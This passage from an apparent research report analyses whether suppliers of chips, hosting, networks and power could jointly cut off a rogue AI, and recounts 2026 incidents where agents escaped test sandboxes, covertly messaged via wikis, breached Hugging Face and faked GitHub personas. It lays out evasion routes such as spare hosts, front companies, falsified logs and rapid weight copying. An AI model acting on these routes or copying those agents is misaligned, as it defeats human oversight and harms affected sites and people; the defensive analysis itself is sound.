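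Yet Kiwi Farms lost Visa, Mastercard and PayPal in 2016, six years before the campaign, and carried on as before. The spam sellers needed card payments because their whole purpose was selling to ordinary customers. A forum needs only enough money to pay its bills, and can raise that in other ways. A rogue AI with some savings might likewise survive without banks, but one that wanted to grow by selling services to the public would be more like the spam sellers.

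Even then, the comparison is too favourable to a refusal coalition. Banks were wary of spam sellers because customers disputed their payments, and brand owners complained because the goods were fake. An AI that did good work under a consulting firm's name would give neither banks nor brand owners a reason to complain.

### Smallpox

Smallpox could return to any country as long as it survived in one, so countries trying to eradicate it faced a weakest-link problem. If p_i is the share of people in country i who are immune, and p* is the share at which outbreaks die out, eradication required

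min(p₁, …, pₙ) ≥ p*

If each patient would infect five others in a population with no immunity, p* is 80%, because only one of those five can then still catch the disease. The virus could keep spreading in one country at 50% even if every other country reached 95%.

Eradicating smallpox required every country to stop it from spreading. Miller, Barrett and Henderson report in *Control and Eradication* that the World Health Organization resolved to eradicate the disease in 1959, but the resolution brought in little international money. Over the next seven years about 30 countries stopped it from spreading, but it remained in the Indian subcontinent, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa. In 1967 the organisation began a more intensive programme, with members sharing a budget of $2.4 million a year. Every country had succeeded by May 1980, when the organisation declared smallpox eradicated.

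In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) asks why smallpox eradication worked and why it nearly didn't. He explains that in theory no country should have wanted to free ride, but some lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease themselves. Others had to help them, and this help proved hard to finance, although theory suggests that it should not have been vulnerable to free riding either. The worldwide benefits of eradication were more than 400 times its costs, so any country that expected to receive even a four-hundredth of those benefits would have gained by paying for the whole programme alone.

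According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, which summarises Barrett's argument, rich countries clearly stood to gain, but free riding among them got in the way, as the theory of payments to the weakest member predicts. Donors eventually paid about $100 million, and the countries that still had smallpox paid about $200 million. The campaign's own historians thought success remained uncertain even in the last years before the final cases. So a benefit-to-cost ratio of 400 was enough, but not by a comfortable margin, which is a warning against relying on high stakes to hold a coalition together.

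### Substitutes, needs and weak members

| | Kiwi Farms | Spam sellers | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Every company able and willing to host, protect or connect it | A handful of banks, for 95% of the products | Every country |
| Who held out | A few companies at a time, including the owner's own | The few banks that sellers could still find | None by 1980 |
| Ease of substitution | A new supplier within days | A new bank often took weeks | Any infected country could reinfect the others |
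| Size of the need | A few servers and a connection | Steady card payments from many customers | One unbroken chain of infection |
| Treatment of the weakest member | Complaints, publicity and lawsuits | Threat of penalties from the card networks | Money and practical help |

The smallpox virus needed very little, and any country could provide it, so it should have been the hardest of the three to stop, judging by need and substitution alone. The world eradicated it anyway, which shows that a coalition can succeed even when it needs everybody.

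A country that eliminated smallpox made its own people safer at once, even while the disease was still common elsewhere. About 30 countries did this after 1959. A host that refuses a rogue AI gets no comparable benefit if the AI simply moves to another host. Nobody profited from keeping smallpox, either. The countries that struggled to eliminate it were short of money and staff, and outsiders could supply both. VanwaTech had the means to refuse Kiwi Farms but chose not to, so changing its decision would have taken a payment or a penalty rather than practical help.

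The spam case falls between the other two. Some banks were willing to serve the sellers, and persuasion would probably have achieved little. But the coalition did not need their agreement, because the card networks could make serving the sellers unprofitable. For inputs to an AI, the number of suppliers may therefore matter less than whether those unwilling to refuse all depend on somebody who can punish them.

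### When the target is an AI

Vu and colleagues doubt that cutting off a site will work for long unless somebody arrests, exhausts or otherwise stops the people who maintain it. The owner of Kiwi Farms didn't need the forum's servers to keep working. While it was down, he could rent new servers, write code and tell members on the messaging service Telegram where to find it. An AI that loses its last host can do none of this until something else restarts it, such as a human ally or a small program on somebody's computer. A complete cutoff lasting one day could therefore do more damage to a rogue AI than 15 days offline did to Kiwi Farms. This also gives the AI a strong reason never to depend on one host. If it always keeps two, it can replace each one that refuses.

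Kiwi Farms also had to be easy for its tens of thousands of members to find. Its operators posted 107 announcements on Telegram in 2022, mostly about when and where the forum was back. Campaigners could read these too and start on the next supplier. A rogue AI has no members to inform and strong reasons to keep its location secret. The forum's shell companies deceived some hosts even though its name was on every page it served. Hosts would find it much harder to recognise an AI that looked like an ordinary business, so removing each of its suppliers may take longer than the weeks campaigners needed with Kiwi Farms.

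No one should expect refusals to halve an AI's activity as they did the forum's. The forum's activity fell mostly because casual members did not bother to follow it from one address to another, and copies of an AI don't lose interest in this way. An AI's loss depends on how many machines suppliers deny it and how soon it can replace them.

Kiwi Farms had small needs, so its survival is mainly evidence about whether an AI could keep running, and only weak evidence about whether one could grow. The forum's owner eventually set up his own hosting company, and an AI could do something similar by buying chips through a front company. But the forum never had to find 60 servers, let alone 50,000 accelerators. The spam sellers are a closer comparison for growth, because they needed a continuing, large-scale service from a few suppliers. However, an AI refused new chips can keep using the ones it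 has, whereas a spam seller is out of business the day its bank refuses it.

Unlike an AI, smallpox couldn't threaten donors or bargain with governments, for example by offering a cure for another disease in return for leaving one province unvaccinated. Countries could also stop vaccinating once the disease was gone, whereas a refusal coalition would have to stay alert for as long as anyone might have a copy of the AI's weights. Even after the smallpox campaign, laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep the virus, and the world accepts this because the few people who hold it are known and guarded.

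The law might help a coalition against an AI more than it helped the one against Kiwi Farms. The owner of Kiwi Farms publicly condemned the crimes that some members committed, and Vu and colleagues think this distance may leave prosecutors without a case. Authorities would be unlikely to show the same tolerance to a host in their own country that knowingly kept a dangerous AI running, though another government might protect it.

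### Famous cases

People remember the smallpox campaign because it succeeded, and someone who knows only that case will overestimate how often every member of a large group does its part. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* cites Barrett's 2003 finding that most eradication attempts had failed and only smallpox had succeeded. Rinderpest, a cattle disease, has since been eradicated too. In a case study of smallpox, the Center for Global Development also warns against assuming that other campaigns could repeat that success.

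Kiwi Farms, by contrast, probably makes refusals look less effective than they are. It was the largest and longest-running forum of its kind, with a technically skilled owner who would not give up. If hosts refused 100 websites, and 90 closed for good while ten returned, researchers and journalists would have much more to write about the ten, so readers would learn about ten failures and hardly any of the successes. Vu and colleagues left a smaller rival called Lolcow out of their data because it had vanished in mid-2022. They do not say why, and it may have had nothing to do with refusals, but forums that disappear for any reason tend to leave little to study.

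The other well-known comebacks, such as those of the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer and the extremist board 8chan, have the same problem. They show that a determined owner can keep a site going even when many suppliers refuse, which is enough to support the one-supplier argument if a rogue AI is at least as determined and capable. They can't show how often this happens. Measuring that would require listing every site that lost its suppliers in a given year and checking which were still online later.

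The spam studies have less of this problem because Levchenko and colleagues tried to cover a whole trade instead of one notorious seller. But test purchases by card work only for tracking sellers who still accept cards. A seller who switched to another payment method would look like one who had closed, so the studies may overstate what the banks achieved.

All three cases also had a target that everyone could identify. People knew what smallpox was, and the forum and the shops had to advertise. Histories like these leave out suppliers that served a hidden customer for years without learning who it was, because nobody ever asked them to refuse.

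## Supplier counts and legal analysis: who would have to refuse today

For an AI running today, the number of suppliers that would have to refuse ranges from one to several hundred. It depends on the input, how much of it the AI needs and whether anyone knows where the AI is running.

### The hardware one model needs

The clearest figures come from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and the weights of a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. Each has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts the newer model on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page.

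Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, comes close to the best closed models on some tests. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model uses a computer's command line. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. But K3.1 Pro came only 13th in a ranking based on real users' sessions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026.

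To run at a useful speed, K3 needs all its weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes, in the fast memory attached to its chips. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, ran K3 on 32 of the older H100s for $64 an hour, and it was ready to answer requests eleven minutes after the software started. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is the same size and also runs on eight B300s. Hyperstack and Spheron both sell GPU time and want this to look easy, but 32 H100s do have enough memory to hold the weights, with 2.56 terabytes between them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, presumably for serving many users at once.

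At Hyperstack's price, one copy costs about $560,000 a year to run, which a small consulting firm could earn. Few homes could host it, because the weights would fill the memory of 49 top gaming cards, at 32 gigabytes each. These figures are only a guide, because a rogue AI might instead be a closed model, and the leading labs don't publish the sizes of theirs.

Training takes far more machines. For each token (a word or part of a word), K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters. By a standard rule of thumb, producing a token takes two operations for each parameter in use, and learning from one takes six. But the main difference is that a model must learn from trillions of tokens before it is any use, and its developer wants that finished within months. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, the total was

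6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

If the training run achieved 40% of an H100's rated 10^15 operations a second, it would take three months on 6,000 H100s, or about 46 years on the 32 that can run the model. An AI whose only goal is to survive never has to do this training, because its weights already exist.

### New chips

Only a few firms could refuse to supply new chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers, whose chips provide the large majority of the world's AI computing power. It measures sales in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about two-thirds of the five designers' total. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000.

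There are even fewer firms further up the supply chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the chips that the four American companies design. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on them. A refusal by either company would do far more damage than one by any single host, but neither is a complete cut set, because Huawei can get its chips from Chinese factories that work without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. Huawei's shipments were only about 3% of the total, but on paper one quarter's worth could run about 4,000 copies of K3.

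The same is true of governments. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with a bloc of the United States and its partners. The American bloc dominates semiconductors and cloud computing, while China dominates critical raw materials and leads in energy. Each side could therefore obstruct the other's production, but stopping all new chips would take both. China is also trying to build a self-sufficient supply chain for AI chips. If it succeeds, China will be a complete path set by itself, and no coalition could cut off an AI without China's participation.

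Chip designers also can't always tell who will use their products. Epoch AI notes that a designer's immediate customer may be a company that assembles servers. To keep chips from a hidden AI, designers would have to track each chip to its final user or stop selling to everyone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes a plan for stopping all sales through a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Production takes place in a few dozen advanced factories, and rival states could easily check that those factories had stopped.

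Even a complete moratorium would take years to threaten an AI's survival. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. If chips last five to seven years, most of those newer chips will still work in 2030. A refusal by ASML would take even longer to threaten the AI, because chip factories could keep using their existing machines as long as they could maintain them. A moratorium would constrain an AI that wanted to grow much sooner, because it would have to take chips from other users.

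### Chips already sold

By the end of 2025, the designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and owners had probably installed 12 to 16 million of them. Epoch AI estimates that five companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owned about a quarter.

The capacity model from the calculation section gives a cut set for each level of need. The table counts all chips sold and assumes that an AI could pool chips from any owners that serve it.

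| AI's need, in H100-equivalents | What that would provide | Smallest group of owners that could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | One copy of Kimi K3 | Every owner with 32 chips to spare |
| 1.7 million | A fleet the size of OpenAI's | The five hyperscalers, plus the owners of 4.1 million of the other 5.8 million |
| 6 million | About three and a half such fleets | The five hyperscalers |
| 16 million | Four-fifths of all the chips sold | Google |

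Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at between 1.3 and 2.2 million AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 50,000 times as much computing power as one copy of K3 needs. A rogue AI between those two sizes could be large enough to do a great deal of harm but too small for the hyperscalers to stop by themselves.

The computing power outside the control of a coalition of the five hyperscalers more than doubled during 2025, even though their share of the total has grown from 63% in early 2024. At the start of 2025 the world had about 6.7 million H100-equivalents. Even if the hyperscalers owned only 63% of those, everyone else had about 2.5 million. A year later everyone else had 5.8 million.

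Nobody has a full list of the other owners, so a coalition can't ask all of them to refuse. They include specialised GPU clouds, AI developers and Chinese companies, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the chips to an "Other" category. Its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI also reports that four or five customers have provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so about half came from others.

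Renting is the easiest way for an AI to use these chips, and the number of companies that rent them out is rising. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* (2025) tracked 209 GPU clouds in November 2025, up from 124 in October 2024. In July 2026, viabandwidth's directory (2026) listed 588 operators, with capacity in 48 countries, but viabandwidth had used network evidence to verify only 157 as running their own machines. Some of the rest may be resellers, in which case one refusal by a shared supplier could remove several at once.

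If each company independently had a 1% chance of serving the AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 71% with 124 companies, 88% with 209 and 99.7% with 588. A small AI would probably find a host at any of these counts, so the uncertainty about the count makes little practical difference.

Getting a very large number of chips would be harder, because other customers are already using them. Epoch AI reports that supply is tight in 2026 and that rental prices have risen about 30%. An AI could probably find 32 chips without anyone noticing, but to get a million it would have to outbid some of the richest companies in the world.

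All these counts assume that the coalition doesn't know which host the AI is using. If it does know, that host can shut the AI down in minutes by itself. If the machines are in a colocation site, where customers keep their own hardware in someone else's building, the building's operator can also shut it down. The AI must then start again elsewhere, and preventing that requires all the remaining hosts to refuse.

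### Network connections

A data centre usually connects to several carriers and may also exchange traffic directly with other networks. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, point out that blocking every path means reaching many private companies, and that any missed path is a problem. Cutting off a known site therefore requires every carrier that serves it to refuse, unless the building's operator agrees to unplug the cables.

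A missed path matters because an AI can do a lot with a poor connection. At 370 tokens a second, the top speed vLLM reports for a single user, K3 produces about 1.5 kilobytes of text a second, which a 1990s dial-up modem could carry. An AI could send instructions and manage its money over a mobile phone or a satellite terminal, but it would need a much faster connection to copy its weights.

A complete disconnection isolates the AI at once, but the AI keeps running on its machines and can act again when somebody reconnects them.

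Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, has explored shutting down the entire internet in response to an AI that has already spread to many countries. Gruetzemacher cites Vermeer's view that this would be particularly difficult, and expects a partial shutdown to disrupt a rogue AI but probably not stop it from spreading. It would also cut off the people trying to coordinate a response.

### Electricity

One utility normally supplies a data centre, but its refusal alone may not be enough to shut the centre down, because data centres have backup power. Their customers expect them to keep running when the grid fails. In *Data Centers and Outages*, Gottlieb describes a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, after which the data centres the substation served used backup power for several days. When a power line near Washington failed, data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts moved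 to backup within about 30 seconds, according to the design firm ZURB.

Governments rely on data centres being able to run without the grid. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their generators during a heatwave so that residents could use more air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). If a utility disconnected a rogue AI's building without also stopping its generators, the effect would be much the same, and the building would keep running on them.

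Some new data centres will hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. These sites still need fuel. In July 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline that would have supplied fuel cells at Oracle's planned 2.5-gigawatt campus, which could delay the project by years. A large data centre with on-site power therefore depends on a gas company and whoever approves the pipeline, instead of on a utility.

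A small deployment escapes even that. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole AI data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips. On that basis, 32 H100s need about 45 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 35 American homes. A diesel generator on a trailer could supply that much, and the owner could buy fuel from any dealer. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which is too much to supply this way.

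### Six ways to stop an AI in the United States

Colgan and colleagues ask what American authorities could do about an AI that had escaped its operator's control. They order the possible responses so that the least precise and most costly come last.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | Its developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
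| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines that the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force carriers to disconnect it | Carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | There are many parties, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
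| 6. Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

If the AI is in one known building and can't leave, fully completing any one of the last three steps would be enough to stop it. The AI can continue only if all three fail, which favors the people trying to stop it. If each step independently had a 50% chance of failing, all three would fail one time in eight.

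But Colgan and colleagues argue that an AI could cause several failures together. It might persuade or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, take over the systems that would carry out the order, or feed its operators false readings so that nothing seems wrong. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed AI for cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and collects payments it describes as consulting fees. The developer has no control over the adapted version, nobody has a full list of the AI's accounts, and the firm's logs look normal because the AI has falsified them.

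Recent evidence on the early steps is mixed. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, describes how Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running ten trials. The monitor caught eight of the 40 attacks in all ten trials and missed half of the 40 in all ten. A developer can shut down a model quickly when the model runs on servers the developer controls. Goujon and colleagues recount how Anthropic cut off all users of Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, after somebody found a way around its safeguards. Nobody can do that to K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

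The proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States would strengthen the same step. According to the German broadcaster DW, an AI company would disable or throttle its own systems to stop a rogue model. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision. In their example, the company legally required to act would lack the technical control to do so.

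Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently stop an AI quickly and legally by cutting its power. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the grid's rules never anticipated an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away. Officials could eventually get a court order, but the AI might copy itself elsewhere first. Colgan and colleagues therefore think that if private companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, with cutting grid power as a weak backup.

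This legal obstacle matters less as the danger grows. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that officials might ignore the law in an emergency that threatened civilisation. Their concern is a moderately dangerous AI running on identifiable hardware, where a utility would have good reason to worry about being sued.

They also limit their analysis to American authority and to AIs that can't quickly re-establish themselves somewhere else. The second limit probably excludes many of the AIs that people worry about. K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about 21 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and the software would take another 11 minutes to start. An AI that had already rented its next host could therefore be running there in little more than half an hour, and a court would have to act faster than that to stop it. If the AI used public weights, the new host could download them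 from the internet, and the AI would have to send only its own records and any changes to the model.

The analysis remains useful for an AI that is harder to move, such as one whose weights are protected by limits on outgoing data, or one that needs thousands of chips at a single site. Even an AI that can move easily must find 32 available chips and a way to pay for them before it leaves.

### From one building to the whole infrastructure

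Gruetzemacher's plan for managing such incidents covers AIs that have already spread. If an AI needs all five of Gruetzemacher's dependencies to operate globally, withholding any one should be enough to stop it from doing so. The claim that some of them alone could sustain it locally makes sense for a site that combines several inputs, such as a data centre with its own generators and stored fuel, but it can't be literally true, since no data centre runs without power.

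The plan has three classes of response. Class 0 disrupts at most a single facility. Class 1 shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network. Class 2 shuts down power and production on a large scale, which could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 for an AI that was about to disempower humanity.

Gruetzemacher expects few incidents between Class 0 and a very broad Class 1. If shutting one data centre isn't enough, the AI has probably spread to many, so shutting two or three is unlikely to be enough either. A refusal coalition could therefore go from needing one member to needing hundreds with hardly any warning.

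Class 1 also works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach, and a sophisticated AI might have moved onto consumer devices. Gruetzemacher concedes that a model spread across such devices could be extremely slow, which limits what it could do there, but it could still wait.

### Licences built into chips

Some proposals would reduce how many suppliers have to cooperate without changing how many there are. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed a chip that runs only with a valid "operating license", which an issuer would renew periodically. If the issuer refused to renew it, a host could not keep serving the AI even if it wanted to. One issuer could then cut off the AI, which would otherwise take the cooperation of several hundred companies.

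If the issuer stopped renewing licences, a chip could keep working until its current licence expired, which would take up to 30 days with 30-day licences. The issuer would also have to know which chips the AI was using to stop it without cutting off everyone else.

No such system is ready. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated tampering and countries would have to coordinate to put them in every cutting-edge chip. In July 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gave hardware controls of this kind its lowest readiness rating, which it reserves for technology without a working prototype. The two assessments may differ less than they seem to, since a basic licence check is much easier to build than one that withstands an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

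Existing chips are a bigger problem, because they have no such mechanism and nobody can add secure hardware to them remotely. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the world's stock will triple again in 2026, to about 60 million H100-equivalents. If it then kept tripling every year and every chip sold from January 2027 needed a licence, only 11% of the world's computing power would work without one by the end of 2028. But that 11% would still be 60 million H100-equivalents, enough for nearly two million copies of K3, and the last of those chips might not wear out until about 2033.

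Tripling the stock each year for three more years would take enormous investment. If it only doubled each year after 2026, a quarter of it would still be unlicensed at the end of 2028. At either rate, licences would limit an AI's growth years before they could threaten its survival, because an AI that wanted a large share of the world's computing power would soon need new chips.

### Tracking chips and checking customers

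Tracking would help a coalition find the owners it needs to persuade. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes two parts of this as technically ready: following shipments through manufacturers and distributors, and inspecting data centres in person. It gives a low rating to chips that securely report their own location. It also warns that tracking will become harder the longer governments wait, which follows from the growth in sales. A register started at the beginning of 2025 would have had to cover 6.7 million H100-equivalents, and one started a year later 20 million.

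Chinese developers already get around American limits on chip exports, and Goujon and colleagues list smuggling among their methods. A register would miss smuggled chips, whose owners already have something to hide from the authorities. Even if the coalition learned through tracking that a state had 50,000 chips in a certain building, it would still have to persuade or force that state to refuse.

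Customer checks are meant for hosts that would refuse service if they knew who the customer was. But an identity check isn't enough in the example from Colgan and colleagues, where the AI works through a real company with a verified billing account. A host that checked the customer's name, address and bank would find nothing wrong. To detect the AI, the host would have to examine what the machines were doing, and honest customers with trade secrets would resist that. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates software that monitors AI workloads as far from ready, and warns that it may be easier to subvert than other methods.

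The rules on who may rent computing power were also unsettled in 2026. In August, Goujon and colleagues reported calls to ban Chinese companies from using American computing power remotely, and listed renting from foreign clouds among those companies' current workarounds. Even strict American rules would still leave operators in dozens of other countries, and a hidden AI would need only the laxest of those operators to rent to it.

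Chip licences could avoid this weakest-link problem if each chip needed signatures from several issuers in different countries. With three issuers and a rule that all must sign, any one of them could stop the AI by refusing. The AI would have to deceive or persuade all three. If each independently had a 1% chance of giving in, the AI would succeed about once in a million attempts. But any one of the three could also switch off everyone else's chips, by mistake or to win a dispute, and the United States and China seem very unlikely to give each other that power.

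## Incident reports of 2026: suppliers that did not know

A supplier that has promised to refuse a rogue AI can keep its promise only if it recognises the AI. In 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves) used outside services in three well-documented incidents. OpenAI's agents turned a German-language wiki into a message board in May and June, and other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Agents that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to deceive people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. None of these services knowingly agreed to serve the agents.

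### Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a way out on 8 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they looked online for anything that might help them pass the test and found login credentials that customers of several services had left exposed. From 9 July they kept files in one customer's account at a storage service that OpenAI has not named. They also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left unprotected. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's own servers. Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents shared messages without permission that week and that 700 of them joined the attack.

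Checks on new customers would not have helped the storage service or Modal, because the agents were using resources that existing customers already had. Modal has confirmed that the agents never broke into its platform, and to Modal the activity looked like a customer's application running.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, removed the agents from its systems, and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know which model the system used, or even whether it was an open-weight model or a commercial one being misused. So Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own servers but not stop them, because the models were running on OpenAI's machines.

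OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After an internal alert on 19 July, it realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. There had been earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but they decided it could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal service. They made repairs and restarted the tests two days later.

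Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the agents without anyone else's cooperation, but even on its own computers this took time. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down the whole family of models, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

During the incident, some suppliers refused service to the victim instead of the attacker. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face got around the refusal with a single substitute, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

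### The German wiki

The agents in this case had to answer research questions and probably had permission to read the web but not to post on it. They found they could still write on some old wikis. On 24 May they began leaving notes on DseWiki, a nearly dormant site for German-speaking programmers, as Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. A moderator noticed the edits on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 more edits in a week, and when they found the moderator was deleting pages, they made backups.

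DseWiki lets anyone edit it, so its operator had in a sense agreed to serve everybody. But the operator had not agreed to carry messages for a company's AI agents, and spent hours cleaning up after them. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*).

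The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst at the start of July. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity ended abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI. The researchers who later found the site think OpenAI shut the agents down. If they are right, OpenAI stopped activity that a moderator had been trying to clean up for almost three weeks.

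Those researchers found the edits only in late August, while searching the internet for unauthorised AI activity. The public learned of them on 4 September from Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Their sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. If staff did shut the agents down in June, somebody at OpenAI had known for more than ten weeks.

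Nolan notes that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident to regulators, or two days if the incident is among the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when.

This silence made it harder for other sites to protect themselves. Within hours of the disclosure, German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was finding more sites by searching for the agents' odd usernames and repeated phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Investigators' counts soon ranged from just over ten additional sites to 23, including a chemistry wiki a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008. Most of these sites were small, and volunteers could not trace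 many of them to any company. But the speed of the search suggests that the sites' owners mainly lacked a description of what to look for, which OpenAI could have given them.

### The British test

Between 25 and 28 July, agents that AISI was testing on a hacking exercise acted against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people on GitHub to pressure the maintainer. Later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

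GitHub hosted this activity without having agreed to it. After AISI told GitHub about it, GitHub confirmed that some of it broke its terms of service. The maintainer refused the code and didn't need to know that an AI had sent it, because malicious code is a reason to refuse any contributor. A host gets no such clue if its customer pays on time and runs software that looks ordinary.

AISI could end the activity alone. On the morning of 28 July, its security team received an alert about unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its account on 4 August, as Cyber Daily reports.

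### Why detection can matter more than willingness

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | British test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose resources the agents used | Hugging Face and customers of several other services | DseWiki and more than ten other sites | GitHub and a file-transfer service |
| When a supplier noticed something wrong | Within a week | After 9 days, as spam | GitHub apparently only when AISI told it |
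| When somebody traced the activity to its source | After 11 days | After about three months, unless OpenAI did so in June | After 3 days |
| When the public learned the source | After 12 days | After 103 days | After 10 days |
| Who could stop the agents | OpenAI alone | OpenAI alone | AISI alone |

The times run from the agents' first use of an outside service in each incident, excluding some scattered use of Hugging Face in May.

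In each case, one organisation could stop the agents on its own because it controlled their access to the models. Cutting the agents off from outside help would have taken refusals from several services in the Hugging Face case and from more than ten sites in the wiki case. This harder option would be the only one left if an AI had escaped.

In the British test, agents were active for about three days before the alert and for up to an hour after it. AISI would have saved at most half an hour by responding twice as fast, but about a day and a half by detecting the agents twice as fast.

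A refusal coalition can fail mainly because its members don't recognise the AI. As an invented example, suppose 200 hosts have all promised to refuse a rogue AI. Two would knowingly break the promise, and each of the other 198 has a 10% chance of not recognising the AI. On average, about 22 hosts would then serve it. Persuading the two dishonest hosts to refuse would still leave about 20, while improving recognition from 90% to 99% would leave about four. Four is still more than enough for an AI that needs only one host, but a unanimous promise may achieve little without better detection.

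Speed matters as well as accuracy. If an AI needs a day to move between hosts and each host takes nine days to notice it, as the wiki's moderator did, the AI can run 90% of the time. If each host refuses it within an hour, it can run only 4% of the time.

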